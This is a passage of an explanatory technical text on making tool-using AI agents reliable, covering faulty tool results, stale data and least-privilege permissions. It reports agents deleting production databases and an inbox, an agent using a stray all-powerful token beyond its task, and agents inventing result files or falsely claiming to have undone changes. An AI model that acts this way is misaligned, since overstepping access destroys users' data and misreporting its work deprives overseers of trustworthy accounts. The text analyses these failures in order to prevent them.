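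Users get fewer answers with the withholding harness. When a quarter of the calls had a fault, agents with the harness answered 67% of the questions and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it they answered 90% and got 24.6% wrong. A shop might well prefer to use the harness for refunds but not for questions about kettle colours. The check also misses some faults. Against six new kinds, it cut wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

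Warnings about faulty tool results work better when they list other tools the agent can try. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used simple rules learned automatically from working calls, such as that a price is always positive. When a result broke a rule, the harness left the result in place and added a notice naming the broken rule and listing other tools to try. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with faulty tools, this raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared when the list of tools was removed from the notice.

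Rules of this kind would not have caught the café owner's list. All 20 of her orders have valid dates and positive prices.

### The same error in a different place

Explicit errors are easier to notice, but the agent still has to choose between retrying the call, correcting it and giving up. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that this choice depends partly on where in the conversation the error appears.

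When a temporary error arrived as an ordinary tool result, the right response was to repeat the call, but five of the first six models did so in at most 37% of cases. The same five models almost always responded correctly when the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note in the user's message.

Removing the failed call made the Llama models much more likely to keep calling a tool after an error that no retry could fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped calling the tool 95% of the time when it received the ordinary tool result, but only 2% of the time when the note replaced the failed call. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. For most other models, the two versions made little difference, and one model did slightly worse with the new message.

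Woo and colleagues then built the version with the new message into the software that runs the model. This version had to recognise errors from their wording, and it added advice on whether to retry, change the call or stop. On ToolMaze, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. They measured no gain on the Loud/Quiet tasks.

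They also tested a coding agent, run on two Qwen models, on six tasks in which a data service refused access. Without the change, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other 5. With the change, it reported the problem in all 12 and never wrote a file. Twelve runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but inventing a data file is bad enough that the change is worth trying.

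Retrying is safe only for calls that do no harm when repeated, so the advice to retry doesn't suit the refund tool. None of this helps with a shortened list, because there is no error message to move.

On ToolMaze, the software identified only 29.8% of the explicit errors well enough to give the right advice. A comparison program that had the exact type of each error did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its advice in the tool result, where advice had generally worked less well. Clear information about what went wrong may therefore matter more than where the model reads it.

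### What a tool should return

Tools currently provide little of that information in a form that software can use. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) tested ten MCP servers by causing 21 harmless failures, such as calls to nonexistent tools. In 18 cases, a flag or error code showed that the call had failed. In the other three, the server marked the result as a success even though the text described a failure. No structured field gave the specific cause or the argument at fault, although the text usually did. No reply indicated whether repeating the call was safe.

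The web has had conventions for this for years. HTTP's Problem Details format separates an error type that programs can read from an explanation for people, and its Retry-After header gives the time to wait. An error from `list_orders` could do the same:

```json
{
  "is_error": true,
  "code": "rate_limited",
  "source": "order_service",
  "retry_after_seconds": 30,
  "safe_to_repeat": true,
  "message": "Too many requests. No orders were read."
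}
```

A successful reply needs fields of its own, so that a short list cannot pass for a full one. Along with the 20 order records, the tool could return:

```json
{
  "is_error": false,
  "filters_applied": {"customer_id": "C-208", "year": 2026},
  "orders_matching": 34,
  "orders_returned": 20,
  "complete": false,
  "next_page": "p2"
}
```

The row counts show that 14 orders are missing, and the model can use `next_page` to get them. The list of filters shows whether the service ignored a condition, provided the tool builds the list from the filters the service applied and doesn't copy it from the request. Dip and colleagues recommend that services go further and reject any parameter they don't recognise. Some databases need a lot of computation to count all matches. In that case the tool can ask for 21 orders and return 20. If it receives a twenty-first, the list it returns is incomplete.

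These fields also clarify what an empty list means. If the tool returns zero matching orders and `complete: true`, it searched and found none. If it had no permission to search, it should return an error.

The shop shouldn't rely on the model to read the flag, given how often models reported numbers that came with a warning. A missing page is easier to deal with than an unreliable count, because the harness can fetch the remaining orders itself before it runs the model again. If it can't, it can withhold the list and return an error. The model doesn't need the list to answer the discount question. A tool that has the database add up the year's orders would return €655, and the café owner would get her discount.

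## Outdated and conflicting data

A tool can return a complete, correctly formatted document that stopped being true months ago. The kettle refund happened because the shop's index still contained the old 60-day return policy. Engineers call such data stale, meaning it was correct when it was stored or read but no longer is.

Stale data can reach an agent from at least six places:

| Source | What the agent reads | What is true | What exposes the gap |
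|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | The carrier takes parcels up to 30 kg | The limit is now 25 kg | The carrier refuses a 28 kg parcel |
| Document index | Customers have 60 days to return goods | They have 30 | An employee checks the refund against the current policy |
| Cache or database copy | Three blue kettles in stock | The last one sold ten minutes ago | The warehouse can't find one |
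| Result from earlier in the session | The delivery address at 11:50 | The customer changed it at noon | A second lookup, or a lost parcel |
| Software documentation | The refund API takes `amount` | It now takes `amount_cents` | An error message |
| Infrastructure state file | No servers exist yet | The live site is running on them | A plan to build everything again |

The renamed argument is the easiest to handle because the service rejects the call and usually returns an error message with the reason. Zhou and colleagues included this case in their tests, using a message that a parameter was no longer valid. Most of the other gaps go unnoticed until someone checks the data against the real world.

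A model's own knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on medical advice that later evidence had reversed. The models made few or no mistakes on reversals from long before their training. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

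Web search helps models answer questions about changing facts. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 144 such questions in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with search.

Database copies stay out of date for a shorter time. Many services keep several copies of a database, and a change takes a while to reach all of them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that an agent checking its own work may read a copy that has not received the change yet. The shop's assistant could correct an address, look it up, find the old one and correct it again. Correcting an address twice is harmless, but the same mistake with a refund could pay the customer twice.

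Unlike instructions that disappear from the context window, results from earlier in a session cause problems by staying there too long. The address the tool returned at 11:50 remains in the text unchanged, even if the record is later updated.

Outdated documentation can also mislead the people who use an agent. Amazon attributed one incident on its shopping site to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an old internal wiki. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon counters that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. By Amazon's account, a person acted on the AI tool's advice, so requiring human approval would not by itself have prevented that incident.

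### How often a copy is out of date

Suppose the shop copies the policies on its website into the assistant's index once a week. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* calculates how often such a copy is out of date. The paper studies web crawlers, which copy pages for search engines.

They assumed that a page changes at random at an average rate λ. If the crawler has just read the page, the chance that it is still unchanged *t* days later is e^(−λt). The crawler reads the page again every *T* days. Averaging the chance over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the copy is correct, and the remainder is the stale share:

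stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a policy changes once every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day. With weekly updates, λT is 7/30, or about 0.233, and the stale share is about 11%.

| Interval between updates | λT | Stale share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 37% |
| 7 days | 0.233 | 11% |
| 1 day | 0.033 | 1.6% |
| 1 hour | 0.0014 | 0.07% |

When λT is small, the stale share is close to λT/2, so updating twice as often roughly halves it. If the crawler picks pages at random instead of following a regular weekly schedule, the stale share rises from 11% to 19%, even though it still reads each page once a week on average.

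The formula also works for a busy cache, which keeps a copy for a fixed time and then fetches a new one. If the stock of blue kettles changes ten times a day, a cache that keeps the figure for an hour is wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 1.7% for one that keeps it for five minutes.

These figures assume that changes come independently and at a constant rate, that every update succeeds, and that questions arrive evenly over time. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that a model of random changes described real web pages well, using data from 270 sites over more than four months. These assumptions fit a return policy less well, because the shop chooses the date of the change and customers may ask about returns most often just after it. But a planned change is easier to handle, since the shop can update the index on the same day.

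A more serious limit in the kettle case is that the formula measures only whether the copy matches the source, and the source may be obsolete. If the shop published the 30-day policy as a new file and left the old 60-day policy in the folder, an hourly update would keep copying the old policy correctly.

### When the agent finds only the old document

Ahmed and colleagues also measured how often an outdated document makes a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms where the correct answer had reversed, with official sources for the old and new answers. They first asked each question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document.

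In the mildest version, the document showed its year and the prompt did not tell the models to follow the document. The document still overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. These figures come from only about 50 questions per model.

A shop has good reason to give such an instruction. Its return policy is probably not in the model's training data, so the model should follow the document. In the study, models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials. Following the document becomes a problem when it is out of date.

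The size of the effect depended on the subject. When Llama-70B, the larger of two Llama models, was told to follow the document, outdated evidence overturned 91% of its correct medical answers. For software questions, the rate ranged from 17 to 35% across four models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

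A date on a document may not be enough for a model to tell whether a rule still applies. In a separate test of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The old rule still applied on one date and had ended by the other. Models given only the dates barely changed their answers. When the prompt also gave the rule's end date, Qwen-72B answered correctly on both dates in all 50 cases. Llama-70B did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less.

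Part of the problem is missing information. A return policy dated January 2025 might still apply in December 2026, and even a careful person couldn't tell from the date alone. They could tell if the policy also said "Applies to purchases before 1 April 2026."

### When old and new documents arrive together

A search often returns both versions. Hu and colleagues tested this with fixed sets of documents that always included the evidence for the right answer. They then added different kinds of misleading documents. GPT-5.4-mini had these results:

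| Documents added to the correct evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus invented facts and old pages with new dates | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone lowered scores by only about 6 points, much less than Ahmed and colleagues found. This is probably because the model had the current page to compare with the old one, though the studies also used different questions and models. Still, a shop should worry more about an index that has only the old policy than about one that has both.

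Always choosing the newest document can lead to the wrong one, because many of the pages on a slightly different question were newer than the right page. Such a page might give a figure for the United States when the question was about the whole world. In the shop, the newest return policy might be the one for business customers.

Hu and colleagues also swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Models do use dates, then, but the dates have to be right. (The benchmark's own answers had aged too. Of the errors the researchers found in the answer keys, 76% were there because the true answer had since changed.)

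Ranking or filtering the documents before the model reads them had mixed results. Ranking by relevance and date slightly lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy in all four tests with misleading documents. Having a model judge each document and discard the bad ones raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when the set included invented facts and visible web addresses. Without the invented facts and re-dated pages, this filtering lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8%. Ahmed and colleagues got better results from ranking by relevance and date, which cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 points. The gain nearly disappeared when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put the old document first.

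A document can also have several dates. The shop wrote its old policy in 2025, and the indexing program may have fetched it again last night. The fetch date doesn't show whether the policy still applies.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models confuse the date a page was revised with the date a program collected it. The models received an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with both dates. The newer version held the right answer. The collection dates were one day apart, and one of them matched the date in the question.

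When the researchers moved the matching date from the newer version to the older one, five open models gave the right answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped, as accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points on a smaller set of pages.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages, so this mistake seems to matter mainly for smaller or older models. The effect was also much smaller when the collection dates were far from the date in the question. A deployer using a small open model can avoid most of the risk by leaving the collection date out of the context.

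Oh and colleagues also used ordinary code to choose the version in force on the date in question and give the model only that one. On questions about the earlier of two dates, this raised the open models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points compared with supplying both versions. The method works only if the software has a record of which documents are versions of the same page. Wikipedia keeps such a record, but the shop would have to create its own.

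### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Outdated records are more dangerous when an agent can delete things. Terraform is a program that creates and removes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. It keeps a state file listing the real resources it manages. If the file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the description as not yet built.

On 26 February 2026 a coding agent deleted the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the platform, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

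1. Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore started to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the job, but some duplicates already existed.
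3. He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the resources of the course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he did not stop it. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform.

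The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

In step 2, Terraform's records no longer matched what was running, because the state file was missing and Terraform had no entry for the live platform. In step 5, however, the older state file was right about the course platform, and Terraform deleted what the file listed. The mistake was about the target, since Grigorev believed the command would remove only the duplicates. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) also classify the deletion as "wrong target" in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*.

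The two mistakes need different fixes. Looking up the address again just before printing the label keeps the shop from sending a parcel to a customer's previous address. But if the shop has two customers called Anna Weber and picks the wrong one, a second lookup returns the wrong Anna's current address, so the harness has to check the customer number against the order instead. The equivalent check for Terraform is to read the list of resources that a command will delete. Terraform normally shows this list and waits for approval, but by Grigorev's account the command ran with automatic approval.

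Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the deletion. They gave agents a task with an old state file and ran it 12 times, half in Codex CLI and Claude Code and half in their own test software. No run caused harm. A version with simulated cloud tools did not reproduce the deletion either. They note that reports of such incidents usually describe the harmful command but little of the session before it. The models they tested may rarely make this mistake at the start of a task, but the result is little evidence of how they would behave in a long session with a half-finished clean-up and two state files.

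Grigorev has since fixed the missing record by moving the state file to shared online storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. To guard against a wrong target, he turned on deletion protection and now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control and restores one every day to check that it works.

### Choosing a remedy

Timestamps are easy to add and help an engineer work out later which data an agent used, but they do little to stop a model from following old data. If the shop uses them, it should label each one clearly as the date the data was written, took effect or was collected.

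Expiry dates work better, but somebody has to set them. When the shop published its 60-day policy, nobody knew when it would end. It is more practical to add the end date when the new policy comes out, and the publishing software can block the new version until an employee has entered an end date for the old one. Code can then remove expired documents from the search results, so the shop does not depend on the model to read the date. A cache instead needs a time limit after which it fetches the data again, and the formula above helps to choose that limit.

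When an action depends on data such as an address or a stock level, the harness should read the record again just before the write. The record could still change in the short gap between this reading and the write, so the harness can send the version number it read along with the update, and the database rejects the write if that number is no longer current. The second reading should come from the main database, because a copy may be out of date. Rereading takes time and computing power, so it makes more sense for refunds and deliveries than for every question about a product's colour. It does not help with an obsolete policy that is still in the folder.

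That problem calls for one authoritative source, which is not always the newest text. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a test in which a recent chat message contradicts a company's official policy, and the policy is still the right answer. In other cases neither text should replace the other. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes outdated information from answers that complement each other and from real differences of opinion or research results. A shop can avoid most of these judgements for its own rules by deciding in advance which record counts. It also has a legal reason to keep its texts consistent. Air Canada lost *Moffatt v. Air Canada* after its chatbot contradicted its website.

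The shop could keep its return periods in a small table:

| Purchase date | Return period |
|---|---|
| Before 1 April 2026 | 60 days |
| From 1 April 2026 | 30 days |

The old rule stays in the table because it still applies to some earlier purchases. The website and the assistant would both use this table, and a tool would look up the purchase date and calculate the deadline. For the kettle, bought 49 days earlier under the new rule, the tool would give a deadline 19 days in the past. A wrong entry would affect every answer, so a second employee should check each change, but the error would only have to be corrected in one place.

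## Permissions that reach further than the task

The agent at DataTalks.Club needed to delete a few duplicate resources, but it had enough access to delete the whole course platform. Gaps like this between the access a task requires and the access granted usually build up through ordinary shortcuts, without anyone intending them.

A coding agent normally runs on a developer's own computer, under her login. The operating system treats the agent's commands as hers, so the agent can open her tax returns as easily as her code.

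Programs often log in to a company's systems through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. If a shop's newsletter, bookkeeping export and support assistant all share one, the account needs every permission that any of the three needs. The assistant can then change invoices, even if its own work doesn't require it. The database log also records all three programs under the same name, so it is hard to find out later which one changed an invoice.

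Tokens often keep working after the task they were created for is finished. An employee might create one in March to move old orders to a new database, and it could still work in December. Issuing a replacement may not disable the old token. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warns customers of Prisma Postgres, a database service, that creating a new connection string leaves the old one working.

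Many access tokens are stored in plain files, where any program that can read the file can use them, and agents read many files. Some agents also keep all their own keys in one place. One example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people install themselves, whose configuration file holds every credential it uses. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that a badly configured installation lets strangers read that file over the internet (Krebs on Security, 2026).

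The available scopes may also be too coarse, because many services let a customer choose which system a key opens but not what the key can do there. Datta notes that customers cannot make a Prisma Postgres credential read-only or limit it to certain tables. If the shop used such a database, an assistant that only looks up delivery dates would need a key that can erase every order, unless the shop put its own software between the assistant and the database.

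### Least privilege and the refund tool

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard form in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle is that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error.

The shop's payment key breaks the principle because it allows refunds of any size on any order for as long as the key exists. To refund the kettle, the assistant only needs permission to return up to €38 on order A-1047 in the next few minutes.

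If the payment company doesn't offer keys with such limits, the shop can keep its key in a small refund service of its own. The service reads the order, checks that it belongs to the customer in the conversation, and issues a permit:

```json
{
  "operation": "refund",
  "order_id": "A-1047",
  "max_amount_eur": 38.00,
  "uses": 1,
  "expires_in_seconds": 600
}
```

The harness attaches this permit to the model's refund request. The service compares the two and contacts the payment company only if they match. The payment key never leaves the service, so the agent cannot find it in a file.

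| Limit | Setting | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The price the customer paid, and €100 without an employee | A refund of €380 instead of €38 |
| Order | The one order in the permit | A refund for A-1074, a stranger's order |
| Time | Ten minutes, one use | A leftover permit that works again next week |
| Daily total | €1,500 across all customers | Hundreds of wrong refunds over a weekend |

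The daily limit matters because the other limits apply to one refund at a time. Three hundred wrong refunds of €38 over a three-day holiday weekend would cost €11,400. With the daily limit, the loss could not exceed €4,500.

The original kettle refund was within all these limits, so to prevent it, the refund service would also have had to check the return deadline before issuing a permit.

### The PocketOS deletion

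PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which these businesses depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent belonged to the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

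The agent needed a Railway token for this, searched for one, and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains for its services. The token also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that PocketOS didn't know this and would never have stored the token if it had. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API carried out the deletion in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

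The volume held the production database. By Crane's account, Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

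Railway replied a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, confirms the request and the deletion but describes the tokens differently. Crane had written that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each could do everything. According to Abdelwahab, customers could choose a token for a whole account, one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. Outside applications could use a separate login system with more specific permissions. The PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

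The two accounts differ less than they appear to. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token can be used, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can be used to do. A token restricted to staging would have kept the agent out of production. But a token for changing the live service's domains has to work in production, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe a project token that can change domains but can't delete anything.

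Abdelwahab writes that the deletion also removed the customer's backups in a way that made them look unavailable. Railway keeps separate disaster copies, which customers don't manage, at another site. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The restoration took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Most of the delay came before they were in contact. A Railway employee told Chandler that a support engineer had thought somebody was already working on the request (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026).

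Some retellings get the facts wrong. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud. The command, reproduced in Crane's statement, went to Railway, as Railway confirms. Chandler writes that PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup, but PocketOS used that backup only as a stopgap until Railway restored the rest of the data.

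Cursor's side is missing. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Leib asked both for comment but printed no reply. Much of the public explanation for the agent's choice therefore comes from the agent itself, which Crane questioned afterwards. It wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match the real cause, so this is weak evidence. The session log is better evidence of what the agent did, and Crane later went through it on video, according to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*

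Before the incident, users had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume in Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API had no such window. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. It also recommends that agents use its MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This is safer, but it would not have helped PocketOS while the agent could still read a file containing a token for the whole account.

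### What went wrong in 290 reports

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show that PocketOS was not an isolated case. They date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

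They measured harm in the 207 reports with confirmed damage or a demonstrated attack. Their percentages leave out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

- Agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%.
- In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.
- In 40%, some or all of the loss was permanent. Another 29% took considerable effort to repair.
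- In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

The 42% figure is the most relevant to permissions, because an agent that can only write inside its project folder cannot damage files elsewhere. Like the other counts from this collection, these percentages do not measure how often accidents happen.

Zhong and colleagues then assigned causes to all 290 reports. People labelled the first 100, an agent labelled the full set, and the researchers reviewed its work.

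| Part of the system | Reports | Causes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instruction not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Safeguard failed (147), fixed rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval switched on (80), approval request too unclear to judge (31) |

The totals for the three parts add up to 491 because many reports have several causes.

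In 50 reports the model understood the task but did more than the user asked. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. A model with an ordinary goal can cause this kind of damage if it has permission to delete files it did not create.

The safeguards failed for a few recurring reasons. Many harnesses apply strict rules to their own file tools but weaker ones to the command line, which can do the same things. Command filters check a command's wording, but its effect depends on much more than that. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, limits damage outside it but leaves everything inside exposed. Limits on the files themselves avoid some of these problems because they apply whatever command the agent uses.

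Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection. They searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. Both collections include GitHub issues about Claude Code, so they probably overlap and are not fully independent evidence.

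An agent with permission to create cloud services can also run up a large bill. In one case that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month without warning the developer. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. A spending limit on the agent's account would have exposed the problem in the first month.

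### Written rules and approval requests

PocketOS had given its agent safety rules. In its explanation, the agent quoted one that banned destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule as written did not cover deleting a Railway volume. An employee would have understood that the rule's purpose applied to a database too.

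Models also break rules that clearly apply to what they are doing. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had undone the change. Among the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found 38 in which the model ignored an instruction, in addition to the 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the context window.

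In February 2026 Summer Yue, a security researcher at Meta AI, asked OpenClaw to look through her overflowing inbox and suggest what to delete and what to archive. According to ForkLog, the agent quickly began deleting everything. The task required only permission to read her mail, and with a credential limited to reading, the agent could not have deleted any messages, however the model handled her request.

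A written rule is text in the context window, and the model has to apply it correctly every time. If a model follows a rule on 99.9% of the occasions when it matters, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 of them is about 63%. An enforced limit can have bugs or gaps, but it doesn't depend on how the model reads the conversation. Written rules are still useful where no limit can express what the deployer wants, such as tact with an angry customer.

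Approval requests let a person check an action before the model takes it, but people get tired of them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues write that a coding session can produce hundreds of requests, so users often approve everything blindly or switch to automatic approval.

Careful reading is hard to keep up when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a developer gets 200 permission requests per session, and one request in every 50 sessions is harmful. She has to approve 9,999 harmless requests for each one she should reject. At ten seconds per request, she would read for almost 28 hours to catch one harmful request.

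Even someone who reads an approval request carefully may not have enough information to judge it. A request to run a setup script, for example, shows the script's name but not which files it will change. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which the request was too uninformative to judge. For refunds over €100, the shop can show the employee the customer's name, the item, the amount, the purchase date and whether the parcel has arrived. It should also keep approval requests rare, because an employee who had to approve all 120 refunds on a busy day would soon click through them out of habit.

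Crane wants providers to make destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the operation by text message or email. The text message is the better option if the agent can't read the phone, since an agent that can send a deletion request can usually type a name too.

### What narrow permissions cost

Tight limits also stop legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. Harnesses then often offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

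A user on Cursor's forum complained that new sandbox features had stopped all remote work between a project and its server. For a developer in that position, the protection has the same effect as an outage. Saltzer and Schroeder foresaw this problem in 1975, when they also asked for protection that is easy enough for people to routinely use correctly.

Narrow rules are particularly hard to write for coding agents because nobody knows in advance which files a repair will involve. Zhong and colleagues therefore suggest deciding some permissions while the agent is working. Their experimental filesystem, YoloFS, prompts the user when a command tries to open a sensitive file that no rule covers.

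A refund tool is easier to restrict because its job hardly changes. If the €1,500 daily limit blocks ten legitimate refunds a month and an employee needs five minutes to release each one, the shop spends 50 minutes a month releasing refunds. That is little work if the limit protects a payment account holding €40,000. The policy search doesn't need similar restrictions because the current policies are already on the shop's website.

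For development work, a deployer can keep production keys out of a test environment that is easy to rebuild, and give the agent wide access to it. The agent can then experiment without repeatedly asking for approval. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token in the file let the agent reach production from there.

### Recording the gap before any harm

Security teams usually act on events. They investigate when a monitoring program flags a suspicious command, and close the case if no harm occurred. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* that this leaves the underlying problem in place. They distinguish an agent's mandate (what people authorised it to do) from its effective authority (what it can actually cause with its tools, credentials and controls). They argue that a lasting gap between the two is a vulnerability, and that a security team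 should manage it as one even if nothing has gone wrong.

CVE identifiers are public reference numbers for flaws in particular software products, and suppliers usually fix these flaws with an update. In the cases Salomon and colleagues discuss, every product may work as documented, but the way the deployer has combined the products creates a danger that an update alone rarely fixes.

The main example comes from a team of three developers who had switched off approval requests for their coding agents. The agents' environments also contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two agents issued commands to delete tables in production. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had recently made them and planned to rebuild them, so no production data was lost and the organisation recorded no incident. However, the system would also have let the agents delete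 a table of customer records.

Salomon and colleagues set four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The arrangement lasts beyond a single event.
2. It affects a kind of task that the organisation approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence to trace and control it.

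PocketOS met these conditions before the deletion. The token was in a file, work in staging was routine, and the agent could use the token to delete production data, which went far beyond its task. A list of tokens and their purposes would not have revealed the problem, because PocketOS believed this token was for domains. Somebody would have had to check what the token could do.

The mandate can be unclear too. Salomon and colleagues propose establishing it from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policies and approved exceptions. If this evidence neither supports nor contradicts an action, someone should review the action before calling it a violation.

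Once a team has recorded a gap, it can narrow the agent's access, add a check, or accept the risk for a fixed period and name someone responsible for it. For the three developers, Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary extra access when a task needs it, and a separate authorisation before an agent changes the structure of a production database. An alert for table deletions would not be enough, since the next task might do damage with a different command. The team should close the record only after retesting every affected setup.

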